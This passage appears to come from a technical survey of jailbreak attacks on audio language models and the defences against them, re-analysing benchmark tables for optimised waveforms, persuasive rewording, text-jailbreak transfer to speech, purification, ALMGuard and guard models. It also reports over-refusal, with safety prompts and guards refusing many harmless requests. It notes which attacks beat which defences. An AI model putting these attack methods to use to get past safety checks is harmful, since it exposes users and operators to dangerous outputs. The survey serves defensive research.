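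Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Ordinary sentences score low and random strings score high, so a threshold separates them fairly well. Audio language models have no established equivalent for checking incoming sound. Such a check would have to accept crackling phone lines, unfamiliar voices and background music while rejecting an optimised change that may be quieter than any of them.

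The argument is sound, but it also applies to images, which are continuous too. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision models, holds 150,528 values, almost as many as ten seconds of speech. If continuity alone made defence difficult, audio and images should be about equally hard to defend.

Several of the strongest attacks don't depend on audio being continuous. Narrative framing and persuasive rewording use clear speech and fluent sentences, so a perplexity check would let them through even if they were typed. Even a perfect detector for optimised noise would not stop narrative framing, which has a 37.6% success rate, or AdvWave's rewording, which has a 96.2% success rate.

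Still, the comparison by Feng and colleagues probably understates how much continuity matters, because it left out optimised waveforms, which succeeded against Qwen2-Audio 83.6% of the time in tests by Chen, Song and colleagues. How much continuity matters depends mainly on who the attacker is. Someone with white-box access to an open model can use all 160,000 values, but someone attacking a commercial service has to prepare the sound on another model and hope that it transfers, which in *SoundBreak* it mostly did not. Rewording the request is probably the better choice for that attacker.

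### How far text safety carries over

A second explanation is that the refusal behaviour these models get from text training does not fully carry over to speech. In JALMBench, the average gap for direct requests is small, with 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones drawing an unsafe answer, but individual models vary widely.

Peng and colleagues attribute the variation to how the models encode sound. They conclude that safety generalises smoothly from text to speech when a model uses discrete audio tokens and interleaved training, in which it learns from sequences that mix speech and text. They think continuous encoders leave a dangerous mismatch unless developers explicitly correct it. They base these conclusions on a close study of three models, and their results for all ten open models provide much less support.

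| Model | Sound enters as | Unsafe, typed | Unsafe, spoken | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% | +0.8 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 |
| SALMONN | Continuous vectors | 38.2% | 38.6% | +0.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous vectors | 12.6% | 14.6% | +2.0 |
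| DiVA | Continuous vectors | 5.3% | 7.7% | +2.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous vectors | 9.8% | 13.0% | +3.2 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous vectors | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 |

Five of the seven continuous models are nearly as safe with speech as with text. Of the three discrete models, only GLM-4-Voice has similar rates for both, and this is uncertain because Peng and colleagues give its spoken rate as 19.5% in one place and 26.4% in another. The same discrepancy explains why their overall average for speech is sometimes 21.5% and sometimes 22.1%. Spirit LM has discrete tokens and interleaved training, yet it has one of the largest differences between speech and text in the table.

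According to Peng and colleagues, Spirit LM and SpeechGPT look safer with speech because they understand audio poorly. On a spoken multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, SpeechGPT scored 3.3% and Spirit LM 9.7%. A model can't give a useful answer to a harmful question it doesn't understand. This leaves GLM-4-Voice as the only good example of safety carried over through discrete tokens, and we can't tell from one model whether the tokens, the interleaved training or something else was responsible.

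Peng and colleagues looked more closely at three models by plotting the vectors from the final layer of each backbone on a two-dimensional map, where similar vectors should lie close together. For LLaMA-Omni, typed harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, but all the spoken requests, harmful or not, fell into one. Its unsafe rate of 58.9% on spoken requests is consistent with a backbone that can't tell harmful speech from harmless speech. For Qwen2-Audio, which also uses continuous vectors, the groups stayed separate in speech as well. Such maps can distort distances, so they are suggestive at best. But they fit the unsafe rates, and they indicate that a developer can keep continuous vectors and still carry safety over from text to speech by training the two to produce similar representations.

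A model can have similar attack success rates for speech and text and still be easy to jailbreak. The 40 persuasive rewordings succeeded against GLM-4-Voice for 90.7% of requests when typed and 93.5% when spoken.

### When jailbreaks carry over too

If a model represents speech and text in the same way, its handling of speech should inherit the weaknesses of its text training along with the refusals. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *The Alignment Curse*, where "alignment" means similarity between the representations of speech and text, not safety training.

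Take a set of jailbreak prompts in typed and spoken form. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{audio}}$ be the distributions of the vectors they produce at some later layer of the backbone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{audio}}$ are the probabilities of an unsafe answer, then

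$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{audio}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad |p_{\text{audio}} - p_{\text{text}}| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

The theorem holds because the remaining layers receive only these vectors, so the answers cannot differ by more than the vectors do. With $\delta = 0.02$, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a jailbreak that works 80% of the time in text must work at least 70% of the time in speech. Once $\delta$ reaches 2, the permitted difference is 1, so the theorem no longer limits the difference. An older system that transcribes speech perfectly and passes on the transcript has $\delta = 0$, so every text jailbreak transfers.

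The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o-Audio, and used three text jailbreaks, PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, in typed and spoken form. PAP is the persuasive rewording that JALMBench also uses, AutoDAN-Turbo generates jailbreak prompts automatically, and ReNeLLM produces prompts that depend heavily on formatting. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it met the harmful request. The average score measures harmfulness rather than attack success rate, but the same limit of $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ applies to any score between 0 and 1. The divergence at the final layer was also estimated for two of the models.

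| Model and attack | Estimated KL | Largest difference allowed | Score, typed | Score, spoken | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
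| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Where the divergence is small, the scores stay within the limit, and InteractiveOmni, which has a large divergence for every attack, shows the largest drops. But on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the score fell by almost the same amount for AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, although the divergence was 15 times as large for ReNeLLM. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that close representations are sufficient for transfer, but it makes the divergence a poor guide to how much an attack will weaken. The estimates are also rough, because the divergence between distributions of long vectors is hard to measure using prompts based on only 100 requests.

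Speech also weakens attacks for reasons unrelated to safety. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that reading ReNeLLM's formatted prompts aloud distorts their meaning. A search for refusal phrases found them in only 4% to 8% of InteractiveOmni's answers to the three spoken attacks. The model nearly always tried to answer and produced something less harmful. Its weaker alignment between speech and text did not protect it from every attack, since two attacks designed for audio scored 0.63 and 0.69 against it. A developer who deliberately kept this alignment weak would therefore get a model that understands speech less well and is still open to other attacks.

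Across the five models, spoken PAP prompts scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.62 for the best attacks designed for audio. A year earlier, Chen, Song and colleagues reported an average success rate of only 9.1% for text jailbreaks converted to speech. The two studies used different attacks, models and measures, but part of the difference may be that newer models understand speech better and so respond to a spoken argument much as they would to a typed one. If so, spoken arguments will become more useful to attackers as audio models improve.

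Restricting users to a microphone gives little protection against an attacker who can prepare a text jailbreak on another model. In a further test, Chen, Yu and colleagues selected prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni and played spoken versions to four other models. The PAP prompts scored 0.71 on average, while two audio-only attacks applied directly to the same four models scored 0.21 and 0.27.

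The theorem applies equally to refusals. For direct harmful requests, the divergence on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could also fall below 2, and the model refused most of them as both text and speech. Chen, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that defences may carry over from text to speech as attacks do. For a closely aligned model, training the backbone to resist persuasive text jailbreaks could improve its resistance to the spoken versions without any new audio data. This training would do much less against an optimised waveform, which is designed to produce vectors unlike those of the words a listener hears.

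## Cleaning or altering the audio before the model processes it

An operator can alter a recording before it reaches the encoder without retraining the model. This may disrupt the tiny adjustments that make an attacker's optimised waveform work. Feng and colleagues distinguish two aims. Threat purification tries to remove the attacker's adjustments while keeping the speech. Defensive activation adds a signal chosen to trigger the model's existing tendency to refuse.

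### Removing the attacker's adjustments

The methods that need the least computation come from ordinary audio processing. MP3 and AAC compression discard details that listeners barely notice, and these are likely to include a quiet perturbation. Smoothing replaces each reading with an average of its neighbours. Downsampling reduces the number of readings per second and then restores it, which removes the highest frequencies. Adding random noise shifts every reading by an amount the attacker couldn't predict, though it doesn't remove anything.

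How well these methods work depends heavily on the model. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested noise, smoothing and downsampling on four open models for comparison with its own defence. One of the attacks was the version of AdvWave that adds a segment of optimised sound to the recording. Noise cut its success rate from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni.

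The noise must have protected Qwen2-Audio by disrupting the optimised sound rather than by making the request unintelligible. It raised the share of words that the model transcribed wrongly from 6.85% to 12.14%. But harmful requests that a language model had reworded and a synthesiser had read aloud still succeeded 40.4% of the time with noise, compared with 45.0% without it, so the model evidently still understood most of what it heard.

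Stronger attacks survive this treatment. In 2025, Chen, Song and colleagues applied AAC compression, MP3 compression and added noise to their AudioJailbreak recordings. When the attacker controlled the whole request, all three methods reduced the success rate, noise most of all, but more than 20% of requests still drew a harmful answer at least once in ten tries. When the attacker could only add sound after another person's request, the success rate stayed above 90%. In this second test, success meant making the model open with a fixed, rude refusal, so the figure measures service disruption, not the release of dangerous information. Some of the added recordings also worked before any optimisation, so they contained no optimised changes for a purifier to remove.

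The same study also tested the harsher distortion of a real room. Chen and colleagues played attack sounds through a loudspeaker after a user's request and recorded the result with a phone. Sounds prepared without accounting for echo never succeeded against Qwen-Audio, but those prepared to withstand it succeeded for 70% to 100% of requests, depending on where the loudspeakers stood. Attackers can prepare for distortion they can predict, and compression is much easier to predict than the acoustics of an unfamiliar room.

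Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. The defender adds enough noise to the incoming recording to mask the attacker's adjustments, then uses the model to reconstruct clean speech from the noisy recording. AudioPure, published in 2023, applied this method to systems that recognise short spoken commands.

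Adding too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, but adding too much hides the words, and the diffusion model then fills the gaps with plausible speech that the user never said. Recognising commands is an easy test because the recogniser only has to pick the right word from a short list. An audio language model needs whole sentences, and often the tone of voice or background sound as well. A purifier trained on speech might damage music that a user is asking about. AudioPure's results are therefore weak evidence that purification would work for conversational models. The two purification defences that Feng and colleagues list for audio language models both use plain added noise.

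### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

All the results so far concern existing attacks. Randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification research, offers a mathematical guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input smaller than

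$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winning label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$. The size of a change $\delta$ is its Euclidean length, $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

Take $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise level that Jin and colleagues used, on a scale where the loudest possible reading is 1. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

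$$R = 0.005 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.0128$$

If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 160,000 readings of a ten-second clip, each can move by

$$\frac{0.0128}{\sqrt{160{,}000}} = \frac{0.0128}{400} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

An ordinary 16-bit recording stores each reading in steps of about $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who moves every reading by about one step, the smallest change the file format can represent.

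One of the attacks that Jin and colleagues tested can move each reading more than 900 times as far. The radius grows in proportion to the noise, so a guarantee against changes of that size would need a $\sigma$ of about 9.4. That is over nine times the loudest reading the recording can hold, and noise that strong would drown out the speech completely.

Noise can stop most AdvWave recordings on Qwen2-Audio even though its guarantee is small, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible change, including one designed with the noise in mind, whereas the AdvWave recordings in that test were optimised for a model without noise.

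Certifying even this small radius takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to estimate $p_A$ by running the model repeatedly. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above 0.933, which gives a radius of about 0.015. Using 10,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and, if all the labels match, roughly doubles the radius to about 0.032.

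There is a further difficulty with applying the guarantee to a model that writes free-form answers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its noisy copies can vote. An audio language model can phrase a refusal in countless ways, and no exact answer need have a majority. A developer could have a judge sort the answers into safe and unsafe, but the guarantee would then inherit the judge's mistakes. It would also say only which label wins the vote, while a user normally receives a single answer. If 90% of the noisy copies draw a safe answer before the attack, the share that still do so after a change of size $\|\delta\|$ is at least

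$$\Phi\left(1.28 - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. At the edge of the certified radius this is $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. The guarantee would hold, yet half of the individual answers could be unsafe. To benefit from the vote, the system would have to answer many noisy copies of every request and refuse when most of the answers were unsafe. Smoothing fits a guard model better, since a guard model outputs a label in the first place.

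### Adding a signal that triggers refusal

Jin and colleagues do the opposite of purification by adding a pattern to every recording. They assume that a model with safety training already has "safety shortcuts", meaning input patterns that make it likely to refuse. If so, a defender can search for one much as an attacker searches for a pattern that produces compliance.

ALMGuard works on the spectrogram that enters the encoder, which has 128 frequency bands. Jin and colleagues took 50 harmful requests in synthetic speech and attacked each with three methods, two that optimise the sound and one that rewords the request. They then searched for a single signal $\delta$ that makes the model refuse as many of the results as possible:

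$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{j} \log \Pr\left(y_j \mid y_{<j},\, S + m \odot \delta\right)\right] \quad \text{with every entry of } m \odot \delta \text{ between } -0.5 \text{ and } 0.5$$

Here $S$ is the spectrogram of an attacked recording and $y$ is a fixed refusal sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." The mask $m$ holds a 1 for each band that receives the signal and a 0 for each band that does not, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The search starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make the refusal more probable. The defender then adds the same 30-second signal to every incoming recording, harmful or not.

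The mask is there to protect ordinary use. For each band $f$, Jin and colleagues measured how strongly a small change affects the probability of refusal, $g_f^{\text{safe}}$, and how strongly it affects the transcription of speech, $g_f^{\text{speech}}$. They ranked the bands by

$$s_f = \frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{speech}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and selected the top 48. Suppose one band scores 0.8 for refusal and 0.4 for speech, while another scores 0.3 and 0.05. The ratios are 2 and 6, so the second band ranks higher although it affects refusal less, because a signal there does much less harm to comprehension.

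ALMGuard adds its signal to the selected bands and keeps the original sound in all 128 bands. The word "mask" can suggest that it silences the selected bands, and descriptions of the method differ on this point. Feng and colleagues describe it correctly. The settings for Qwen2.5-Omni confirm this, because Jin and colleagues selected all 128 bands for that model, and silencing them would have erased the recording.

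An experiment without the mask also shows that the signal provides the protection and the mask keeps the model usable. On Qwen2-Audio, three attacks had an average success rate of 14.4% when the signal was added to every band and 16.6% when the mask limited it to 48 bands. But the share of words transcribed wrongly was 26.85% without the mask and 8.70% with it.

The selected bands also don't seem to be where attacks are concentrated. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) used ALMGuard's mask to filter the perturbations of AdvWave-P, an attack that makes small changes throughout the recording. Suppressing the selected bands left the attack with a 15% success rate, while suppressing random bands with the same share of the perturbation's energy left it with 17% on average. The lowest of the 20 random results was also 15%, so the comparison is inconclusive.

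### How well ALMGuard works

Jin and colleagues tested six attacks on four models, with a language model as judge. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | What it alters | No defence | Added noise | Smoothing | Downsampling | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave | Adds optimised sound after the request | 53.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave-P | Changes the whole recording slightly | 68.5% | 22.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 7.8% |
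| Gupta and colleagues' attack | Adds optimised sound before the request | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| PAIR-Audio | Rewords the request | 39.1% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| PAP-Audio | Uses persuasive wording | 41.2% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 36.0% |
| ICA | Puts harmful examples in the text context | 18.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| All six | | 41.6% | 25.4% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 14.6% |

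The paper's abstract gives an average of 4.6% for "advanced" attacks designed for audio, but this is the figure for AdvWave alone. The average over all six attacks is 14.6%.

ALMGuard is clearly the best of the four methods against optimised sound, and it also works on the attack by Gupta and colleagues, which was not used in its training. However, its lead over plain noise comes mostly from LLaMA-Omni, where the average success rate over the six attacks was 8.1% with ALMGuard and 38.2% with noise. On the other three models, the averages were 16.8% with ALMGuard and 21.1% with noise. On Lyra-Base, noise did much better than ALMGuard against AdvWave (0.2% compared with 10.6%). All the results come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

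The percentages also correspond to whole numbers out of 520 recordings, not 470, which suggests that the test included the 50 requests used in training. Including them would lower the attack success rates only slightly. If ALMGuard blocked all 50, AdvWave's success rate on LLaMA-Omni would be 3.2% for the remaining requests, compared with the reported 2.9%.

An attacker who knows the added signal is a much more serious problem. Jin and colleagues used AdvWave to optimise an attack sound against LLaMA-Omni with ALMGuard's signal already in place. The attack's success rate was 11.9% lower than the 78.1% it reached against the undefended model. That means 66% or 69%, depending on whether the reduction is in percentage points or relative, compared with 2.9% for an attacker unaware of the defence. The five other defences all ended above 70%, and smoothing made the attack more successful than no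 defence did. Jin and colleagues conclude that ALMGuard is strongly robust to adaptive attacks. It did best of the six, but it is not robust if it fails for about two requests in three. An operator could train its own signal and keep it secret, which might help, though Jin and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the method but not the signal.

They also offer a theorem as a reason to expect protection against unseen attacks. It states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average loss on future attacks exceeds the average loss on $n$ training examples by no more than

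$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The loss here is the one the search minimises, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test on the unseen attack is better evidence than the theorem, which assumes that the examples are independent draws from the attacks the model will meet in use, and that the signal was fixed before anyone looked at them. Neither assumption holds, because future attackers will not limit themselves to the same three methods and the search fitted the signal to those same examples. The bound would be loose even if both held. With 150 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 0.11, which would allow the typical probability of each token in the refusal to fall from 100% to about 27% in a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

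A company that rents a model cannot use ALMGuard, because finding the signal requires the model's gradients and adding it requires access to the spectrogram.

### Harmful words in clean speech

No purifier can remove a harmful meaning, so even a perfect one would leave a clearly spoken dangerous request unchanged. The results for persuasive wording fit this, as the success rate was slightly higher after noise, smoothing or downsampling, although with only 145 requests the increase may be chance.

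An added signal doesn't have this limit, because it acts on the model's tendency to refuse and doesn't depend on detecting anything wrong with the sound. ALMGuard reduced the success rate of reworded requests on LLaMA-Omni from 40.9% to 12.8%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, however, it reduced the success rate of persuasive requests only from 77.9% to 70.3%, even with the signal in every band. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining ALMGuard with other defences.

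### The cost to comprehension

Any change to the incoming sound affects ordinary users too. On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard raised the share of words transcribed wrongly from 6.85% to 8.70% and lowered the quality of answers on a general audio benchmark from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. Jin and colleagues call these changes negligible, though transcription errors rose by about a quarter. The quality score fell further on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 7.26 to 6.02. Lyra-Base improved slightly on both measures.

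None of these tests measures how often ALMGuard makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is a serious omission because its signal is trained to produce a refusal.

Cleaning can hurt comprehension even when the recording is noisy. In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mixed everyday sounds into speech and then applied four standard noise-reduction tools, from simple filters to neural networks. The tools usually made the models perform worse, a result they call a "denoising paradox". The table shows Qwen2-Audio's results with four classroom sounds, such as typing and coughing, in the background.

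| Task | Clean speech | Noisy speech | After the best tool | After the worst tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors (lower is better) | 3.45% | 14.63% | 30.61% | 55.74% |
| Spoken arithmetic | 66% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| Following spoken instructions | 49.6% | 29.6% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
| Recognising emotion | 51.5% | 33.7% | 32.6% | 23.6% |
| Recognising the speaker's gender | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
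| Answering questions about a passage | 79.9% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 63.8% |

The tools lowered performance in 86 of 96 comparisons across all six tasks and four levels of classroom noise. The ten exceptions were mostly small, and eight involved answering questions or following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models handle natural background noise better than the distortions left by noise reduction. This is plausible, since speech encoders learn from many noisy recordings and probably from few badly cleaned ones. If they are right, training an encoder on cleaned recordings might remove much of the penalty, but they did not test this.

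The noise in *RSA-Bench* was ordinary background sound, so the results bear on how much a purifier would harm the model's performance on benign recordings, but they don't show how well these tools would remove an attack. Performance on benign recordings matters because an operator can't tell in advance which recordings contain an attack and would have to clean them all, including those from people calling from a noisy classroom.

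## Guard models, transcripts and safety prompts

Cleaning a recording cannot make a harmful request safe, so an operator also needs a way to judge what the speaker is asking for. Guard models and safety prompts try to do this without changing the main model's weights or activations. Their effectiveness depends first on which part of the exchange each one receives.

### What each protection receives

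The simplest defence is to transcribe the recording and pass the transcript to a text guard. This can work well on plainly harmful requests. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard 3, a widely used text guard, the exact English wording of the AdvBench requests, and it flagged 98.1% of them. It flagged only 67.0% of the requests in another collection, SaladBench, so a text guard can miss harmful requests even with a perfect transcript.

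Real transcripts also contain recognition errors. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, trained one text guard on clean text and another with text converted to speech and back, which introduced such errors. The guard trained with errors classified 93.6% of spoken test items correctly, compared with 90.2% for the guard trained on clean text.

A transcript can be enough to catch even optimised sound, if the recording still contains the harmful request in words. The text guard trained with errors scored 100% on recordings made with AdvWave. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and age, and background sounds. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mixed sounds from adult or violent videos into harmless speech and asked models questions such as whether the recording was suitable for a five-year-old.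 Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the harmful content in 88.6% of these recordings. The transcript contains only the harmless speech, so a text guard would have nothing to flag.

An output guard checks the finished answer, so it can catch dangerous instructions however the attacker altered the request. It would still fail Yang and colleagues' test, because "Yes, that is suitable" is harmless unless one knows what is in the recording. Judging answers may also be harder than judging requests. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a guard for text, images, video and audio, scores 86.4% on average at detecting harmful requests and 72.9% at detecting harmful answers, though the two tasks use different test items.

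A safety prompt instructs the main model to look for harm, without adding a second model. The main model receives the whole recording, but the prompt helps only if the model can then detect the harm.

### Guards that take the sound itself

Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, attached a small classifier to the encoder of Whisper. The encoder turns a recording, padded or trimmed to 30 seconds, into $T = 1{,}500$ vectors $e_t$, and the guard averages them:

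$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

A two-layer network converts $h$ into a probability that the speech is malicious. Only this network needs training, and it has about 130,000 parameters. Ranjan and colleagues at the voice AI company Emvo used 6,310 clips that actors recorded in a studio, 2,000 of them malicious. On 947 clips held back for testing, VoiceShield missed 7 of the 300 malicious ones and flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones.

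This test was much easier than detecting jailbreaks. The malicious clips were mostly attempts to take over a voice system, for instance by asking for its hidden instructions or a customer's card number. The safe clips included requests to set a timer or tell a joke. A guard can separate the two without learning to tell a dangerous chemistry question from a legitimate one. All the speech was in English, and Ranjan and colleagues warn that VoiceShield will not work reliably in other languages.

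They argue that averaging is an advantage because malicious intent usually runs through a whole utterance. When it doesn't, averaging weakens the signal. If a harmful request takes up 6 seconds of a 24-second recording, it supplies only a quarter of the vectors that represent speech.

SALMONN-Guard, by Yang and colleagues, is a far larger guard. It is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio and text, fine-tuned on about 10,400 examples, 82% of them harmful. It examines the recording and any typed message together, which matters when the typed question is harmless alone but refers to something harmful that two speakers discuss in the recording.

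| What the recording contains | Gemini 2.5 Pro fails | SALMONN-Guard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech overlapping harmless speech | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Harmful sounds behind harmless speech | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| A harmful dialogue, with a harmless typed question | 63.9% | 14.1% |

The paper's abstract says SALMONN-Guard reduces the overall attack success rate to 20%, but its results table gives 11.3%. The three rates above are all below 15%, so no weighted average of them could be 20%.

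SALMONN-Guard also did well on two JALMBench attacks that were absent from its training, with failure rates of 0% and 3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it has learned general principles of malicious audio manipulation. That goes further than the evidence, because they did not test harmless recordings altered in the same ways, and a guard that blocked every oddly edited recording would get the same result. They did test 400 harmless recordings as controls for the overlapping speech and background sounds, and SALMONN-Guard flagged none of them. They had no such controls for the dialogues, so the study doesn't show how often it would refuse an innocent question about a conversation.

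Other large guards also explain each verdict in writing. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples to give a label, the kind of violation and a reason. Their paper, *OmniGuard*, is unrelated to the guard of the same name by Verma and colleagues. Explanations help people review blocked requests, but they take time to generate. Making such a guard bigger may improve its performance only slightly. The 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-Omni scored 85.9% on harmful audio requests and the 7-billion version 86.0%, while Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion parameters, scored 83.6%.

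### Reading the main model's own vectors

Verma and colleagues avoid running a separate guard on the sound. Their OMNIGUARD is a small classifier that reads the vectors the main model has already computed. To choose a layer, they look for one where a recording and its transcript produce similar vectors. With $a_i$ for the vector of recording $i$, $t_j$ for that of transcript $j$, and $N$ pairs, the score for a layer is

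$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(a_i, t_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(a_i, t_j)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If matching pairs average 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, the layer scores 0.5. In LLaMA-Omni, the best layer was number 21 of 32. Verma and colleagues converted English examples from a text safety dataset into speech and trained the classifier on that layer's vectors.

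Its accuracy averaged 93.1% over nine audio test sets. Several of these, including AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Its lowest accuracy, 82.0%, was on a set that also contains harmless items.

Even so, the result is surprising for LLaMA-Omni. The model answered most spoken harmful requests in the tests by Peng and colleagues, and its final layer did not separate harmful from harmless speech. OMNIGUARD's accuracy suggests that an earlier layer contains information about harm and that the model does not use it when it answers.

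OMNIGUARD adds very little computing time. On typed requests, Verma and colleagues found it about 120 times as fast as the quickest separate guard. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out rented models. An attacker's optimised sound could also distort the vectors that the classifier uses, and Verma and colleagues report no test of this.

### Combining the voice with the words

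Some requests are a problem only because of who is speaking. AudioGuard handles these by running two detectors side by side. One takes the waveform and scores it for a child's voice, for more than 6,000 public figures and for sounds such as gunfire or screams. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and scores the text for 15 kinds of harm. An operator then writes rules that combine the scores. A rule might block a request when

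$$s_{\text{child}} \ge 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad c_{\text{sexual}} \ge 0.5$$

where $s$ is a score from the sound and $c$ a score from the transcript. The operator can change the rules without retraining either detector. But a rule of this kind fails if either detector misses its part. If each catches 90% of cases and their errors are independent, the rule catches 81%.

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on a benchmark they built from the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms. An answer counted as correct only if both the sound label and the content label were right. For speech, AudioGuard scored 83.2%, while Gemini 3, prompted to act as a guard, scored 35.7%.

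Nearly all of that gap comes from identifying the speaker. On content alone, AudioGuard's text guard scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 scored 93.4%. The prompt asked each general model to name the celebrity or say that the speaker was a child, so a model trained not to identify people by voice would fail even if it understood the request. The benchmark also kept only unsafe examples that ordinary transcript moderation had missed, which makes text guards look weaker than they would in everyday use.

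Some of the figures also conflict. On recordings made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard's joint accuracy is 89.0%, while its sound detector alone scores 79.0%. A joint score counts only the cases where both labels are right, so it can't be higher than the score for either label alone. AudioGuard's lead is believable, since a detector trained on voices ought to beat a general model at recognising them, but its size is uncertain.

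In other tests, background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on speech slightly, from 83.2% to 79.3%. Language had a larger effect. A version of the text guard trained only in English had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms) of 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish and 0.56 in Hindi. Average accuracy stayed above 80% with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, but fell to 36% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.9.

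### The guard and the prompt on the same attacks

Each of these guards was scored on its own test, so the scores can't be compared. Feng and colleagues ran the same test on two of the protections, VoiceShield and a safety prompt, using the ten open models and the attacks described earlier.

| What the attacker changes | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
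| Meaning: known jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Meaning: narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Meaning: request placed among harmless ones | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Manner of speaking, repeated sampling | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Waveform, repeated sampling | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Mean of the six rows | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

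Feng and colleagues call the mean an attack average, but it includes the direct requests. Without those requests, the three means are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

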